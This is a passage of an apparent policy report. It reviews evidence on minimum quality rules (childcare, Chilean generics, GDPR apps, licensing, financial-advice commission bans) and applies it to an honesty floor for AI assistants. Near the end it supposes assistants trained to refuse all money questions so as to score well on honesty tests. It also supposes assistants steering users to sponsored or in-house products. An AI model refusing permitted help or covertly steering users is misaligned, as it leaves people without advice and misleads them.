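Floors in other markets have often both raised quality and driven sellers out. Stricter rules on American childcare and Chilean generic drugs cut the number of sellers and probably raised the quality of what remained on sale. After Europe's data protection law took effect, the number of apps in Google's store fell by about a third, but researchers dispute how much of this the law caused.

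The effects of minimum standards are hard to measure because governments don't tighten rules at random. A state whose parents care a lot about childcare may have strict rules and also have good centres because parents demand them, so simply comparing it with other states would overstate the effect of the rules. The better studies follow the same places or products over time and compare those whose rules changed with those whose rules didn't.

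### Childcare centres

American states regulate childcare mainly through its inputs, such as the number of children per carer and the education of staff. Hotz and Xiao (2005), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, matched these rules to census records of childcare centres in 1987, 1992 and 1997. They treated each postal code as a local market and used changes in state rules to estimate the effects. Only nine states changed their rule on carers for infants in that time, so the estimates for that rule depend heavily on what else happened in those states.

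The average state allowed about 4.4 infants per carer. Lowering the limit by one infant reduced the number of centres in an average area by 9% to 11%. Hotz and Xiao's *On-Line Appendix* (2010) indicates that fewer centres opened and more closed. The remaining centres did not hire extra staff, so they probably did not make up for the lost places.

The losses were concentrated in poorer areas. The estimated loss in areas with very low incomes was about two thirds of a centre per postal code, when the average postal code had about four. Areas with very high incomes had a small estimated gain. Hotz and Xiao suggest that richer parents wanted more childcare once the rules reassured them about quality, while in poorer areas the higher cost mattered more. If so, Leland's argument about reassurance held for people who could afford the better product.

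The study measured quality by accreditation from a national association, which inspects centres that apply and sets requirements well above any state's minimum. Lowering the limit by one infant raised the share of accredited centres by about 4 percentage points, a large change given that only 9.4% of centres were accredited even in 1997.

Closures explain little of the rise in the accredited share. If a tenth of centres closed and none of them had accreditation, the share would rise only from 9.4% to 10.4%. Some of the remaining centres must have improved enough to qualify, or new accredited ones must have opened. This fits Ronnen's prediction that firms above a floor improve to stay ahead. A simpler explanation is that accreditors also look at staffing, so a centre that had hired more carers to satisfy the state was already closer to qualifying.

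The rule on directors' education did worse. Requiring directors to have one more year of education reduced the number of centres by 3% to 4% and lowered the accredited share by 1.7 percentage points.

One possible reason is that centres save elsewhere to pay for what the rule demands. The economist David Blau has argued that rules on inputs can therefore leave quality unchanged or even lower it. In Hotz and Xiao's example, a state requires teachers to have degrees, and centres respond by employing fewer teachers and more low-skilled aides. In a 2007 study of centres in four states, Blau found mostly insignificant effects of regulation once he controlled for differences between places.

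Job advertisements provide more direct evidence. *Minimum Quality Regulations and the Demand for Child Care Labor* (Ali, Herbst and Makridis, 2021) uses the many changes states made to childcare rules during the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate the rules' effects. Stricter limits on group sizes and on children per carer led centres to advertise fewer jobs and shift away from higher-skilled ones. More of the advertised jobs fell short of state legal requirements. The rules also reduced the share of mothers in the labour force, an effect that a study of centres alone would miss.

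### Where the children went

American states regulate family day care homes, where one person looks after a few children in the carer's own house, less strictly than centres. When states lowered the limit for centres by one infant per carer, the number of homes did not change significantly, but the average home's revenue rose by roughly $1,800 a year, or about a fifth.

Some of this may reflect higher prices. But if homes kept charging the typical $3,000 a year per child, $1,800 would mean about three extra children for every five homes. None of the homes had employees, so the same person would have looked after more children, and some children would have received less attention even though the rule was meant to give each child more.

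Earlier research cited by Hotz and Xiao found that centres do more than homes for children's language and school readiness. Children who moved from centres to homes were therefore probably harmed by both the change of setting and the crowding. The evidence on where children went is weaker than that on closures, because Hotz and Xiao had only state totals for homes and inferred the number of children from revenue.

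This is a real-market example of the difference between the use-weighted average and the population average. Average quality in regulated centres probably rose, while some children ended up outside them. Hotz and Xiao don't combine the effects on the two groups, and conclude only that some families gained and others lost.

### Generic drugs in Chile

Generic drugs contain the same active ingredient as an original brand-name drug whose patent has expired. In Chile in 2010, branded generics cost on average about six times as much as unbranded ones, and the originals about ten times as much. Even so, unbranded generics had less than 30% of sales. Buyers had some reason to be cautious, because Chile did not require proof that a generic worked as well as the original.

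From 2011 the government phased in a requirement that a generic drug's active ingredient be absorbed at about the same rate, and to the same extent, as that of a reference drug, usually the original. The head of the national drug agency said in 2012 that she had no doubt prices would fall.

*Quality Regulation and Competition* (Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre, 2022) follows 1,780 prescription drugs from 2010 to 2017 in 115 markets, each defined by an active ingredient. The government set different deadlines for different ingredients, but in practice it enforced the rule when a drug's five-year licence came up for renewal. Two similar drugs could face the rule years apart only because their makers had first registered them at different times.

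The number of drugs on sale fell by 21%, and the average price paid rose by 13%. Over half of the price rise came from higher prices for drugs that stayed on the market. The rest came mostly from new, more expensive drugs and from shifts in what people bought.

The cost of the test explains much of the exit. A test cost between $48,000 and $240,000, while the median drug brought in $99,100 a year from pharmacies. For ingredients with below-median sales, the number of drugs fell by 30% and prices rose by 26%. For ingredients with higher sales, the number of drugs fell by 13% and prices did not change significantly.

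### Why the verdict on Chile changed

By 2022, Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre had concluded that the reform made people better off, but two earlier versions of their paper judged it a failure. In the 2018 version, they wrote that the cost of complying had overturned the reform's intended effects on competition. *Quality Regulation and Competition* (2019) reported 25% fewer drugs, 10% higher prices and a 20% fall in sales, with no significant change in measures of drug quality.

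The 2022 version differs mainly in putting a value on hidden quality, which Atal and colleagues inferred from which drugs left the market. In their model, testing a drug from a developing country costs about $185,000, or about $9,300 a year at 5% interest. The average generic earned $50,800 a year before fixed costs, so its maker would normally pay for the test if the drug could pass. When profitable drugs like this disappeared, Atal and colleagues inferred that some of them would have failed.

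On this reasoning, 96% of branded generics but only 67% of unbranded ones met the standard before the reform. Removing the third that failed raised the expected quality of an unbranded generic from 0.67 to 1, on a scale where 1 is the value buyers place on the original drug's quality. But buyers' remaining distrust of unbranded generics fell only from 0.99 to 0.95 on the same scale.

Weighted by sales, average quality rose from 0.91 to 1. Atal and colleagues estimate that consumers gained $36 million a year after paying the higher prices, and that society as a whole gained $35 million. The gain to society would be $63 million if the remaining distrust of tested generics is a mistake.

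The second difference is that the 2019 version found a 20% fall in sales, while the 2022 version found no significant change in the total amount sold. There is therefore no clear sign that people went without medicine. The case for the reform would have been much weaker if the 2022 version had also found that fall.

The evidence is mixed on whether buyers came to trust unbranded generics. The price of these drugs rose by about 18%, yet their market share did not fall significantly, which suggests that people valued them more. In the model, however, the reform raises their share from 26% to 37%, and the direct comparison between markets shows no such increase.

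The estimated gain also depends on the model's inference that profitable drugs left the market because they were bad. If they left for another reason, such as the shortage of testing laboratories that delayed the reform, the model could have classified good drugs as bad and overstated the benefit. Recalls and reports of harm did not change in a way that could settle the question, because they mostly record whether drugs are safe and provide little evidence of whether they work.

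### Would disclosure or subsidies have done better?

Atal and colleagues used the same model to compare the reform with two alternatives. Under disclosure, every maker would pay for the test and buyers would see the result, but drugs that failed could stay on sale. Under a full subsidy, the floor would stay and the government would pay for the tests.

| Policy | Unbranded generics on sale | Their average price | Consumers' gain per year | Total gain per year |
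|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | −28% | +30% | $36.1 million | $35.3 million |
| Floor with free tests | −20% | +13% | $40.3 million | $33.4 million |
| Disclosure | −4% | +19% | $36.7 million | $31.1 million |

The floor and disclosure benefit consumers almost equally, so a regulator who cared only about consumers would have little reason to prefer either. Disclosure keeps more drugs on sale, which holds prices down, but a few people still buy the bad ones. The floor comes out about $4 million ahead in total because companies no longer pay to test and market drugs that few people would want.

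The comparison assumes that buyers notice and understand the test result, which probably makes disclosure look more effective than it is. Chilean buyers may well have needed help to do so, because few had heard of the test before the reform and makers rarely took it voluntarily.

Free tests help consumers most, but taxpayers have to fund them. The total gain is slightly smaller than without a subsidy, because raising taxes has its own costs and more companies spend money entering the market. A subsidy helps much more in small markets, where it reduces the fall in the number of firms by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 in large ones. This suggests subsidizing tests only for products that serve few people.

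### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to protect personal data and, in many cases, to get users' consent before processing it. It works like a floor on privacy, though it is not a quality standard for apps as such. Privacy, like honesty, is hard for users to judge, and many apps, like some AI assistants, are free and earn money from advertising.

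*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47%. The apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

The value of the lost apps depends on whether they were already on the market or never launched. Developers know how many users an existing app has, so Janßen and colleagues expect the law to remove mainly unpopular ones. But nobody knows in advance whether a new app will succeed, so fewer launches can also mean fewer hits. If one new app in a hundred becomes a hit and developers can't predict which, a fall from 200,000 to 106,000 new apps per quarter reduces the number of hits from 2,000 to 1,060.

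The data fit this account. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the law reduces users' benefit from apps by 32%. That figure leaves out whatever users gain from better privacy, so it is not the floor's net effect.

The larger problem is that the law may not have caused the apps to disappear. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing out its store at the same time. In December 2017 Google had announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was getting better at detecting copies. More than 116,000 apps vanished on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, and about half a million had gone by the end of April. Apple's store, where the law applied equally,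 lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, about the same share as before.

Apple's store is an imperfect comparison. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once, so abandoned apps were less likely to accumulate in Apple's store, leaving fewer for any law to remove. Still, the timing makes it unsafe to attribute the whole third to the law.

A survey of 650 German developers gives some independent evidence that the law reduced the number of both existing and new apps. One in seven said they had removed an app because of it, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. These figures leave out developers who gave up entirely, and they can't show whether the effect was anywhere near as large as a third or a half. Google's stricter review and new search methods could also have discouraged new apps.

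If the Oxford researchers are right, the episode is partly evidence about a different floor, a minimum standard that Google, a private company, set when it removed many outdated apps and copies. App downloads still rose by about 16% between late 2017 and late 2018, so users evidently did not miss most of the removed apps. That figure does not capture the loss of apps that developers never released.

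### Licensed teachers and tradespeople

Occupational licences set minimum standards for people instead of products. In *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (2020), Larsen, Ju, Kapor and Yu compared American states that changed their requirements for teachers between 1991 and 2007. They measured teachers' quality by how selective their universities had been. Stricter requirements raised the lower end of the quality distribution among secondary school teachers, without a significant loss of quality in poor districts. Selectivity is a rough measure, since a graduate of a selective university may teach badly.

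*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson, 2020) found less benefit from licensing on a website where people hire tradespeople to work on their homes. The site began showing workers' licences at different times, so the researchers could compare customers' choices before and after a licence appeared. Customers responded much more to prices and reviews than to licences. In states and trades with stricter licensing, customers had fewer workers to choose from and paid more, but were no more satisfied.

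Customers can tell whether an electrician arrived on time more easily than whether the wiring is safe, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. A licence could therefore improve quality that customers can't see without changing their ratings. A regulator who judged an honesty floor by users' ratings of answers could miss improvements in the same way, especially since people in several experiments rated flattering answers higher.

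### The cases compared

| Case | Sellers | Price | Quality among buyers | People left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare, one infant fewer per carer | 9% to 11% fewer centres | No estimate | Accredited share up about 4 points | Some children probably moved to more crowded homes |
| Generic drugs in Chile | 21% fewer drugs | Up 13% | Up, according to the model | No significant fall in sales |
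| Apps after the GDPR | A third fewer apps and 47% fewer new ones, cause disputed | No estimate | More privacy, partly from an earlier trend | Users who would have liked apps that never appeared |
| Teachers | No estimate | No estimate | Bottom of the range up | No significant loss in poor districts |
| Home services | Less competition | Up | No change in satisfaction | No estimate |

The number of sellers fell wherever researchers measured it, but that number is a poor guide to what happened to quality. In Chile, a fifth of the drugs left the market, yet buyers probably gained. A smaller fall in childcare did more visible damage because the people affected turned to worse alternatives.

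None of the cases supports the prediction that the best sellers get worse, and the childcare results slightly suggest the opposite. But most of the studies measured the number of sellers, average quality or the bottom of the quality range, so they could easily have missed a decline at the top. The Chilean model could not have shown one, because it assumes that each drug's quality stays fixed.

### What carries over to AI assistants

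The Chilean result on small markets probably applies to AI assistants too, because an honesty test would also be a fixed cost. Assistants for a small profession or a minority language would be most at risk of leaving the market. Their departure would barely change the use-weighted average, but their users might have no good substitute.

One way to reduce this cost is to accept foreign tests, as Chile often did when they came from countries with high standards, such as the United States and Canada. Atal and colleagues estimate that certification cost only about $7,000 for drugs from developed countries, although that figure is imprecise. Governments could save companies a similar expense by recognising each other's honesty tests.

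How often companies must repeat the test matters more for AI than for drugs. A Chilean certificate lasts until the maker changes the formula or the production method, which may be many years. AI companies change their models every few months, and builders can rewrite an assistant's instructions in an afternoon. Requiring a new test after each change would turn a cost that Chilean drug makers paid once into a regular one, but without new tests the certificate would soon be out of date.

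The gain from reassurance is harder to reproduce with AI assistants. It depended on two thirds of the cheap drugs being good, so that people who had avoided cheap drugs had something to switch to. A 10% limit on cheating would remove every open-weight model that Gray Swan tested, leaving users few cheap products to trust. A 20% limit would keep at least one open-weight model on sale, and more might pass if their makers could retrain them in time. The option to retrain is an advantage over the economic model of Chile's drug market, in which makers of bad drugs could only leave.

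A limit on infants per carer makes every childcare place more expensive, which helps explain why poorer areas lost centres. Honesty training, by contrast, is mostly a fixed cost, and the same model can serve rich and poor users. A ban on commissions is the closer parallel, because people who couldn't afford a subscription would lose most if free assistants closed.

An honesty floor for assistants could cause a smaller or larger shift to less regulated providers than the childcare rules did. Parents moved their children because centres had fewer places, and an honesty floor would not limit how many people ChatGPT can serve. But a home carer can look after only a limited number of children, while a foreign website can take on millions of users within weeks, so an unpopular rule could cause a much larger shift.

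Builders of AI applications are like app developers in that they are numerous, need little money to start and can't predict which products will succeed. A costly floor could prevent some good products without anyone knowing, so a regulator should watch how many new assistants appear as well as how many close. The few companies that train the largest models are not like app developers, so the findings on app entry are very weak evidence about them.

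## Did conflict-of-interest rules improve financial advice?

Rules against conflicts of interest have probably improved financial advice for the people who still receive it. American savers earned slightly more where brokers owed them a fiduciary duty, and British advisers sold fewer high-commission products after Britain banned commission. But the American duty reduced the number of brokers, and many British advisers left the profession around the time of the ban. There is much less evidence about people who went without advice.

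Financial advice is the closest precedent for a rule on paid influence in AI assistants. Clients struggle to judge the advice they get, even in hindsight, because a poor return may come from bad advice or bad luck. The company that makes a product often pays the adviser who recommends it, just as the bank in the savings example pays the assistant's maker $50 for each new customer. Most of the rules in this section restrict who may pay advisers or require advisers to put clients' interests first, whereas the childcare and drug rules regulated staffing or the product itself.

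### American brokers with a fiduciary duty

American law divides financial advisers into two main groups. Registered investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty in every state. Brokers, who usually earn commission, long faced a weaker federal rule that required only "suitable" recommendations, so they could recommend whichever suitable product paid them the most. But courts in some states also held brokers to a fiduciary duty.

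Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these differences to study sales of deferred annuities, savings products that can later provide a retirement income. They compared sales on opposite sides of state borders, where clients are likely to be similar but brokers' duties differ. A fiduciary duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points. On $100,000 that would otherwise grow at 4% a year, an extra 0.25 points adds about $3,600 over ten years. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

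The higher returns could come from bad brokers closing or from their advice improving. Suppose the clients of four brokers earn 2.0%, 2.4%, 2.8% and 3.2%, an average of 2.6%. If the duty adds paperwork and the worst broker closes, the average rises to 2.8%. If the duty instead makes bad advice legally risky and the worst broker switches to products that earn 2.8%, the average also rises to 2.8%, but all four brokers stay. If paperwork drives out the best broker, the average falls to 2.4%.

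Bhattacharya and colleagues separate the two causes with a model of which firms enter the market and what advice they give. Paperwork affects whether a firm enters, but only a higher cost of giving bad advice gives a firm already in the market a direct reason to recommend different products. They find that both effects mattered. In their simulations, the quality of advice keeps improving as the duty becomes stricter, though a very strict duty could still harm people who lost access to a broker.

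A minimum honesty standard would add a fixed cost for AI companies through compliance tests and make biased answers more expensive through penalties. The penalties would be more useful because they would improve the assistants of companies that stay in the market.

### The Labor Department's rule

In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. The economists Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied its effect on variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them and whose fees vary widely. Brokers tended to earn more for selling annuities with higher fees. Before the rule, sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

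Sales of high-fee variable annuities then fell by 52%. The variable annuity market was already shrinking, so the change in what people bought is better evidence of the rule's effect than the fall alone. Sales became more sensitive to fees, and insurers made low-fee annuities more widely available relative to high-fee ones. A rule for brokers thus changed what insurers offered. A rule for application builders could similarly change what model providers offer, if enough builders wanted a model that ignored commissions.

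Only parts of the rule took effect, starting in June 2017, before a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2018. If sales of high-fee annuities had recovered at once, that would have been good evidence that the rule caused the fall. But in April 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American brokers, proposed a replacement called Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in June 2020. It requires brokers to act in their retail customers' best interest but still allows most commissions. Firms that expected another rule within two years had little reason to rebuild their old product range, so sales after the ruling can't show what brokers would do without any rule.

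### Britain's ban on commission

Britain banned commission on investment advice at the end of 2012 as part of reforms called the Retail Distribution Review. Advisers had to agree a charge with the client instead of taking money from the company whose product they recommended. The reforms also raised the minimum qualification for advisers from roughly the level of a school-leaving exam to that of the first year of university.

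The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the results for the British regulator, the FCA. Its *Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that advisers sold fewer products that had paid high commission and more that had paid little or none. For example, they became more likely to recommend tracker funds, which copy a market index cheaply. Online investment platforms were also changing what people bought, but the review concluded that this could not fully explain such a sudden change around the date of the ban.

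The timing also helps separate the effect of the ban from that of the new qualifications. Advisers could take the exams at any point before the deadline, so better training would probably have changed their recommendations gradually, whereas the ban took effect on a single day.

It is unclear whether banning commission made investing cheaper. Before the ban, a typical share fund charged 1.5% a year, of which 0.5 points went to the adviser, 0.25 to the platform and 0.75 to the fund company. Afterwards the client paid each of them separately. A client whose fund charged 0.65% and whose platform charged 0.35%, both real prices from the time, paid less than before only if the adviser charged under 0.5% a year. Adviser charges rose for at least some clients, and Europe Economics could not tell whether the total had gone up or down.

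The ban also left other conflicts in place. In 2013 the FCA found that many product makers and advice firms had agreements that could have the same effect as commission. Most advisers charged a percentage of the money invested, and many charged only if the client went ahead. An adviser who charges 3% of the amount invested would earn £600 if a client followed advice to put £20,000 of savings into a fund, but nothing for advising the client to repay an expensive £20,000 loan instead.

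Europe Economics concluded that people who still received full advice were more likely to receive good advice. It based this on the products sold and the advisers' qualifications, because it was too early to see how clients' investments turned out. Clients showed no clear increase in trust, and many still didn't understand what they were paying. This made it hard for them to compare advisers, so the ban did little to strengthen competition on price.

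### Did the ban drive advisers out?

The number of British advisers fell 23%, from about 40,500 in 2011 to 31,150 in 2014. Most of those who left did so before the ban took effect. Banks accounted for 58% of the decline, and they had reason to leave because customers were moving online, branches were becoming less profitable, and regulators had recently punished several banks for selling unsuitable investments. When Barclays announced its withdrawal in 2011, it said the business was becoming less commercially viable. Europe Economics judged the reforms at most a partial and indirect cause of the banks' exit.

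Excluding banks, the number of advisers fell by about 3,900, or roughly a tenth of the 2011 total. The qualification rule probably explains part of the decline, since about 40% of advisers who planned to retire early in 2012 gave the new professional standards as their main reason. Nobody has cleanly separated the departures caused by the exams from those caused by the loss of commission.

Later figures do not show a continuing decline, though they are hard to compare. According to MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market*, the regulator counted 35,000 advisers in 2012 and 36,400 in 2019. But the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) reports 27,000 professionals advising on investments and pensions. The two counts probably define advisers differently. The FCA's 2025 survey of advice firms found about 31,000 advisers, a number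 stable since 2021, although the number of firms fell by 15% over the same period. Counting only firms would therefore have been a misleading way to measure how much advice was available.

### Who went without advice?

The "advice gap" usually refers to people who could benefit from financial advice but don't get it. Europe Economics distinguished those who weren't looking for advice, those who wouldn't pay what it really cost, and those whom advisers turned away.

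The ban on commission probably had its largest effect on people who were unwilling to pay for advice. Commission had hidden the price, and many clients believed the advice was free. It had also allowed wealthy clients to subsidise poorer ones, because a percentage of a large investment paid for time spent on small ones. Charges agreed in advance made both the price and the subsidy visible. Many firms eased the change by taking their fee out of the money invested, so fewer people gave up on advice, but advisers still had an incentive to recommend investing.

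Advisers turned away fewer people than critics feared. In one survey, 38% of advisers had stopped serving some clients because they might be unprofitable, but the average was only nine clients in the year to mid-2014. Over the same period, the average firm gained 26 clients overall. Banks had been good at persuading people who weren't looking for advice to start investing, so their exit may have left more of those people without help.

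The share of adults taking advice later grew from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020. But the FCA found in 2020 that 54% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest, about 8.4 million people, had received no formal support with investment decisions in the previous year. Two thirds of people who hadn't sought full advice thought they didn't need it, and some were probably right. The FCA also found that firms faced little competitive pressure to offer cheaper services or attract less wealthy clients.

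Going without advice can cost savers more than getting biased advice. In the FCA's illustration, £10,000 kept in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum in investments grew to £21,905. If biased advice had led a saver into investments that earned one percentage point less each year, the saver would have ended with about £20,000, which is £1,900 less than with honest advice but £8,300 more than in cash. On these figures, a ban that removed the bias without changing the cost of advice would help savers on average only if fewer than about one in five stopped investing because of it. Investments did well in that decade, so staying in cash would often cost less than this, and a ban could then help on average even if more savers stopped investing.

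### Britain's reforms in 2026

The advice gap remains wide. Only about 9% of British adults take financial advice, according to the FCA's Financial Lives survey. *FCA flags access and diversity gaps in advice market* (Abdi, 2026) reports that those who do are mostly older and wealthier. Nearly one in five investors turns to social media for help, according to the FCA's *Millions of people set to get extra help with investments and pensions*.

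The FCA has responded by allowing simpler kinds of help. *Almost half of UK consumers want greater financial support* (Marchant, 2026) reports that firms have been able to offer "targeted support" since 6 April 2026. This lets a firm suggest a product that would suit people in similar circumstances without examining the customer's whole financial position. The FCA expects firms to offer it to at least 18 million people over ten years.

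A second proposal covers personal advice for people with simple needs, such as someone with a single sum to invest. The FCA wants to let advisers gather only "sufficient" information about these clients, and to replace compulsory annual reviews with reviews when clients need them. The regulator planned to publish its final policy in the last quarter of 2026, according to *CP26/10*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

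The proposal keeps both the qualification standards and the requirement that clients pay for advice themselves. The FCA has also opened a discussion about trail commission, the yearly payments that some advisers still receive for products they sold before the ban. Thirteen years after the ban, the FCA is trying to narrow the advice gap by reducing the work each piece of advice requires, without bringing commission back. This suggests the FCA thinks the ban does more good than harm, although no study has tested what would happen if Britain lifted it.

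### Bans in the Netherlands and Australia

The Netherlands banned commission on mortgages, life insurance and other complex products in January 2013, and extended the ban to investment services a year later. Banks and insurers that sell their own products must also charge customers separately for advice. Without that requirement, a bank could advertise free advice and recover the cost through the price of its mortgages, while an independent adviser would have to charge a fee. The requirement protects independent advisers from that competition, but customers can no longer get advice that looks free.

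Australia's ban shows that advisers can still favour their own company's products when a rule covers payments between companies but not in-house sales. From July 2013 Australian law banned most new commissions on investment products and required advisers to act in their clients' best interests. In January 2018 the Australian regulator, ASIC, published a review of the country's five largest banking and financial services groups, which both made products and employed or licensed advisers. Outside companies supplied 79% of the products on the advisers' approved lists, yet 68% of clients' money went into the groups' own products. In three quarters of the files that ASIC checked, the adviser had not shown that they complied with the best-interests duty.

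Some clients may have wanted to keep everything with one bank, so a preference for in-house products doesn't prove that clients were harmed. Still, ASIC's findings suggest that a broad duty achieves little unless someone regularly checks the advice. The findings matter for AI because several makers of assistants also sell other products, and a company that accepts no commission could still train its assistant to favour its own shop, phone or office software.

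The number of Australian advisers then fell from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to under 16,000 in 2023, a far larger drop than Britain's. The original ban is unlikely to be the main cause, because it was already more than five years old. From 2019 advisers had to meet much tougher education standards, including a national exam. A public inquiry into misconduct led several large banks to leave the business, and the last commissions on older investment products ended in January 2021. The remaining advisers' fees rose sharply. An official review in 2022 recommended simpler rules so that more people could afford help, much as the British regulator has since proposed.

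| Rule | Quality of advice | Price | Supply | Other changes at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty for brokers in some US states | Returns up 0.25 points | No estimate | 16% fall in entry of affected firms | Few, because the study compares places |
| US Labor Department rule | 52% fall in sales of high-fee annuities | Shift to lower fees | No estimate | Shrinking market; replacement rule soon proposed |
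| British commission ban | Less bias towards high-commission products | Advice dearer for some; total unclear | 23% fewer advisers, 2011 to 2014 | Qualification rules; exit of banks |
| Australian ban and later reforms | Strong preference for in-house products remained | Advice much dearer | Over 40% fewer advisers, 2018 to 2023 | Education standards; inquiry; exit of banks |

The American border comparison is the strongest evidence in the table because little besides the rules changes at a state line. The large falls in Britain and Australia came when regulators were also demanding more qualifications and banks were leaving, so they are weak evidence of what a ban on paid influence would do by itself.

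### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Disclosure looks like a milder alternative to a ban, since advisers can keep their commission if they admit to it. But it backfired in an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it more closely. The estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

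| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate by the person advised |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by a further $4. The people they advised became more sceptical, estimating about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3.40 below it without disclosure. But this offset only about $2.70 of the extra $4, so their estimates ended up further from those of people who had received honest advice.

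Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the client to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about exaggerating because the client has been warned.

Later experiments found that the result depends on the setting. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure helped when investors could also punish a biased adviser. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found in 2010 that experience and reputation can remove disclosure's perverse effect. Advisers in the original experiment had no lasting reputation to protect, unlike an AI company with millions of subscribers. But reputation restrains a company only if people eventually discover its bad advice, and hidden commissions make that unlikely.

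Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers turn down the conflict of interest, an option the coin experiment had not offered. When advisers knew they would have to disclose a conflict, more of them avoided it, and their advice became less biased. This finding is the best argument for disclosure in the AI market. A company that must print "we earn $50 if you choose this bank" next to every recommendation might give up the $50 to avoid the embarrassment, though a company that depends on commissions can't.

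Disclosure can also pressure clients. In experiments published in 2013, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after learning of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Someone using an AI assistant alone should therefore feel less pressure, although people who treat the assistant as a friend may still feel some.

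These results may not transfer to a language model. There is no obvious reason why disclosure would make a model feel less guilty, but its maker might steer users harder once the law treats a disclosed commission as acceptable. The model might also write a more persuasive case for the sponsored option to offset the warning. Researchers could test this by repeating Wu and colleagues' flight experiments with and without an instruction to disclose the sponsorship, and counting how often the model recommends the more expensive flight.

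### Would cheap AI advice close the gap?

Human advisers leave out poorer people largely because advice takes time. According to the FCA's survey of advice firms, the typical British adviser has 150 clients, each with about £250,000 in assets and bringing in about £2,000 a year, or 0.8% of those assets. At the same rate, a client with £10,000 would bring in £80 a year, which would pay for very little of an adviser's time.

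An AI assistant can answer one more question at almost no cost. ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan cost $8 a month in January 2026, or $96 a year, which is 0.8% of $12,000. If a subscription could provide honest advice of similar quality to an adviser's, people with a small fraction of a typical client's wealth could afford it. A ban on commission should then leave fewer people without advice than it did when every client needed hours of an adviser's time.

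Britain had low-cost automated investment services in 2020, but only 1.3% of adults had used one in the previous year, partly because people were wary of unfamiliar brands. Many people already use ChatGPT, so unfamiliarity is a much smaller obstacle, but unwillingness to pay may be a larger one. Many people who ask a free assistant about savings would probably refuse to pay $8 for the answer, even if better advice would earn them $70 a year.

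For that reason, the gap could reappear among people on free plans. Free assistants funded by commission would have to find other income, limit their service or close. In the advertising model of Ji and colleagues, a company may also worsen its free plan when it earns less from ads. The people affected would be those least able to pay, as in Britain, and some would turn to social media or an unregulated assistant.

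A company could replace the commission with a fee that users pay only if they act on the advice, as many British advisers did. Users would like this better than a subscription, but it would create a new conflict. Suppose a saver with $10,000 already earns 4.4% and the best account pays 4.5%. Switching is worth $10 a year, but a company that charges $50 per switch would still gain from recommending it. A flat subscription avoids this problem because the company earns the same whether the user switches or stays.

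AI companies could also abandon a single topic, an option human advisers largely lacked. If a rule made answers about money legally risky, a company could train its assistant to refuse them and keep all its users. No firm would disappear from the market, and the remaining answers might score higher on honesty. British firms were slow to develop simple advice partly because they feared what the regulator and the ombudsman would later decide. A conflict-of-interest rule for assistants could reduce that fear by stating what a short, limited answer must contain, as the British reforms now try to do for human advisers. A regulator could then measure the gap in advice by asking each assistant the same ordinary money questions every few months and recording how many it declines to answer.

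## What happens to honesty that the test does not measure?

Every honesty test covers only part of what people mean by honesty. An assistant that refuses every question about money, for example, could score well while its users go without advice. Once a law penalises failures in the tested part, companies may also improve the untested part, leave it alone, or neglect it to save effort for what is tested.

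### When tasks compete for effort

Teachers face a similar choice if their pay depends on exam results. They may work harder on the basic skills the exam tests and spend less time on creative thinking, which it leaves out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that the outcome depends on whether the two tasks compete for effort or support each other.

Suppose an AI company puts 4 units of effort into preventing false statements and 4 into reducing flattery. The government then sets a limit on false statements that takes 8 units to meet, but doesn't regulate flattery. If both tasks need the same researchers, extra work on one makes the other harder to staff, and the company might cut half a unit of work on flattery for every unit it adds on false statements. But the tasks could also support each other. Training a model to stick to the evidence may make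 it harder to talk out of a correct answer. Work on flattery would then achieve more, and the company would do more of it.

| | Effort on false statements | Effort on flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 4 | 4 |
| After, if the tasks compete | 8 | 2 |
| After, if they are unrelated | 8 | 4 |
| After, if they support each other | 8 | 6 |

Even when the tasks compete, total effort rises from 8 to 10. Users lose only if a unit of work on reducing flattery is worth more than twice as much to them as a unit of work on reducing false statements.

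Holmstrom and Milgrom studied rewards instead of legal limits, but the logic is the same. With exact measurement, their formula for the best reward is

value of the measured task − *k* × value of the unmeasured task,

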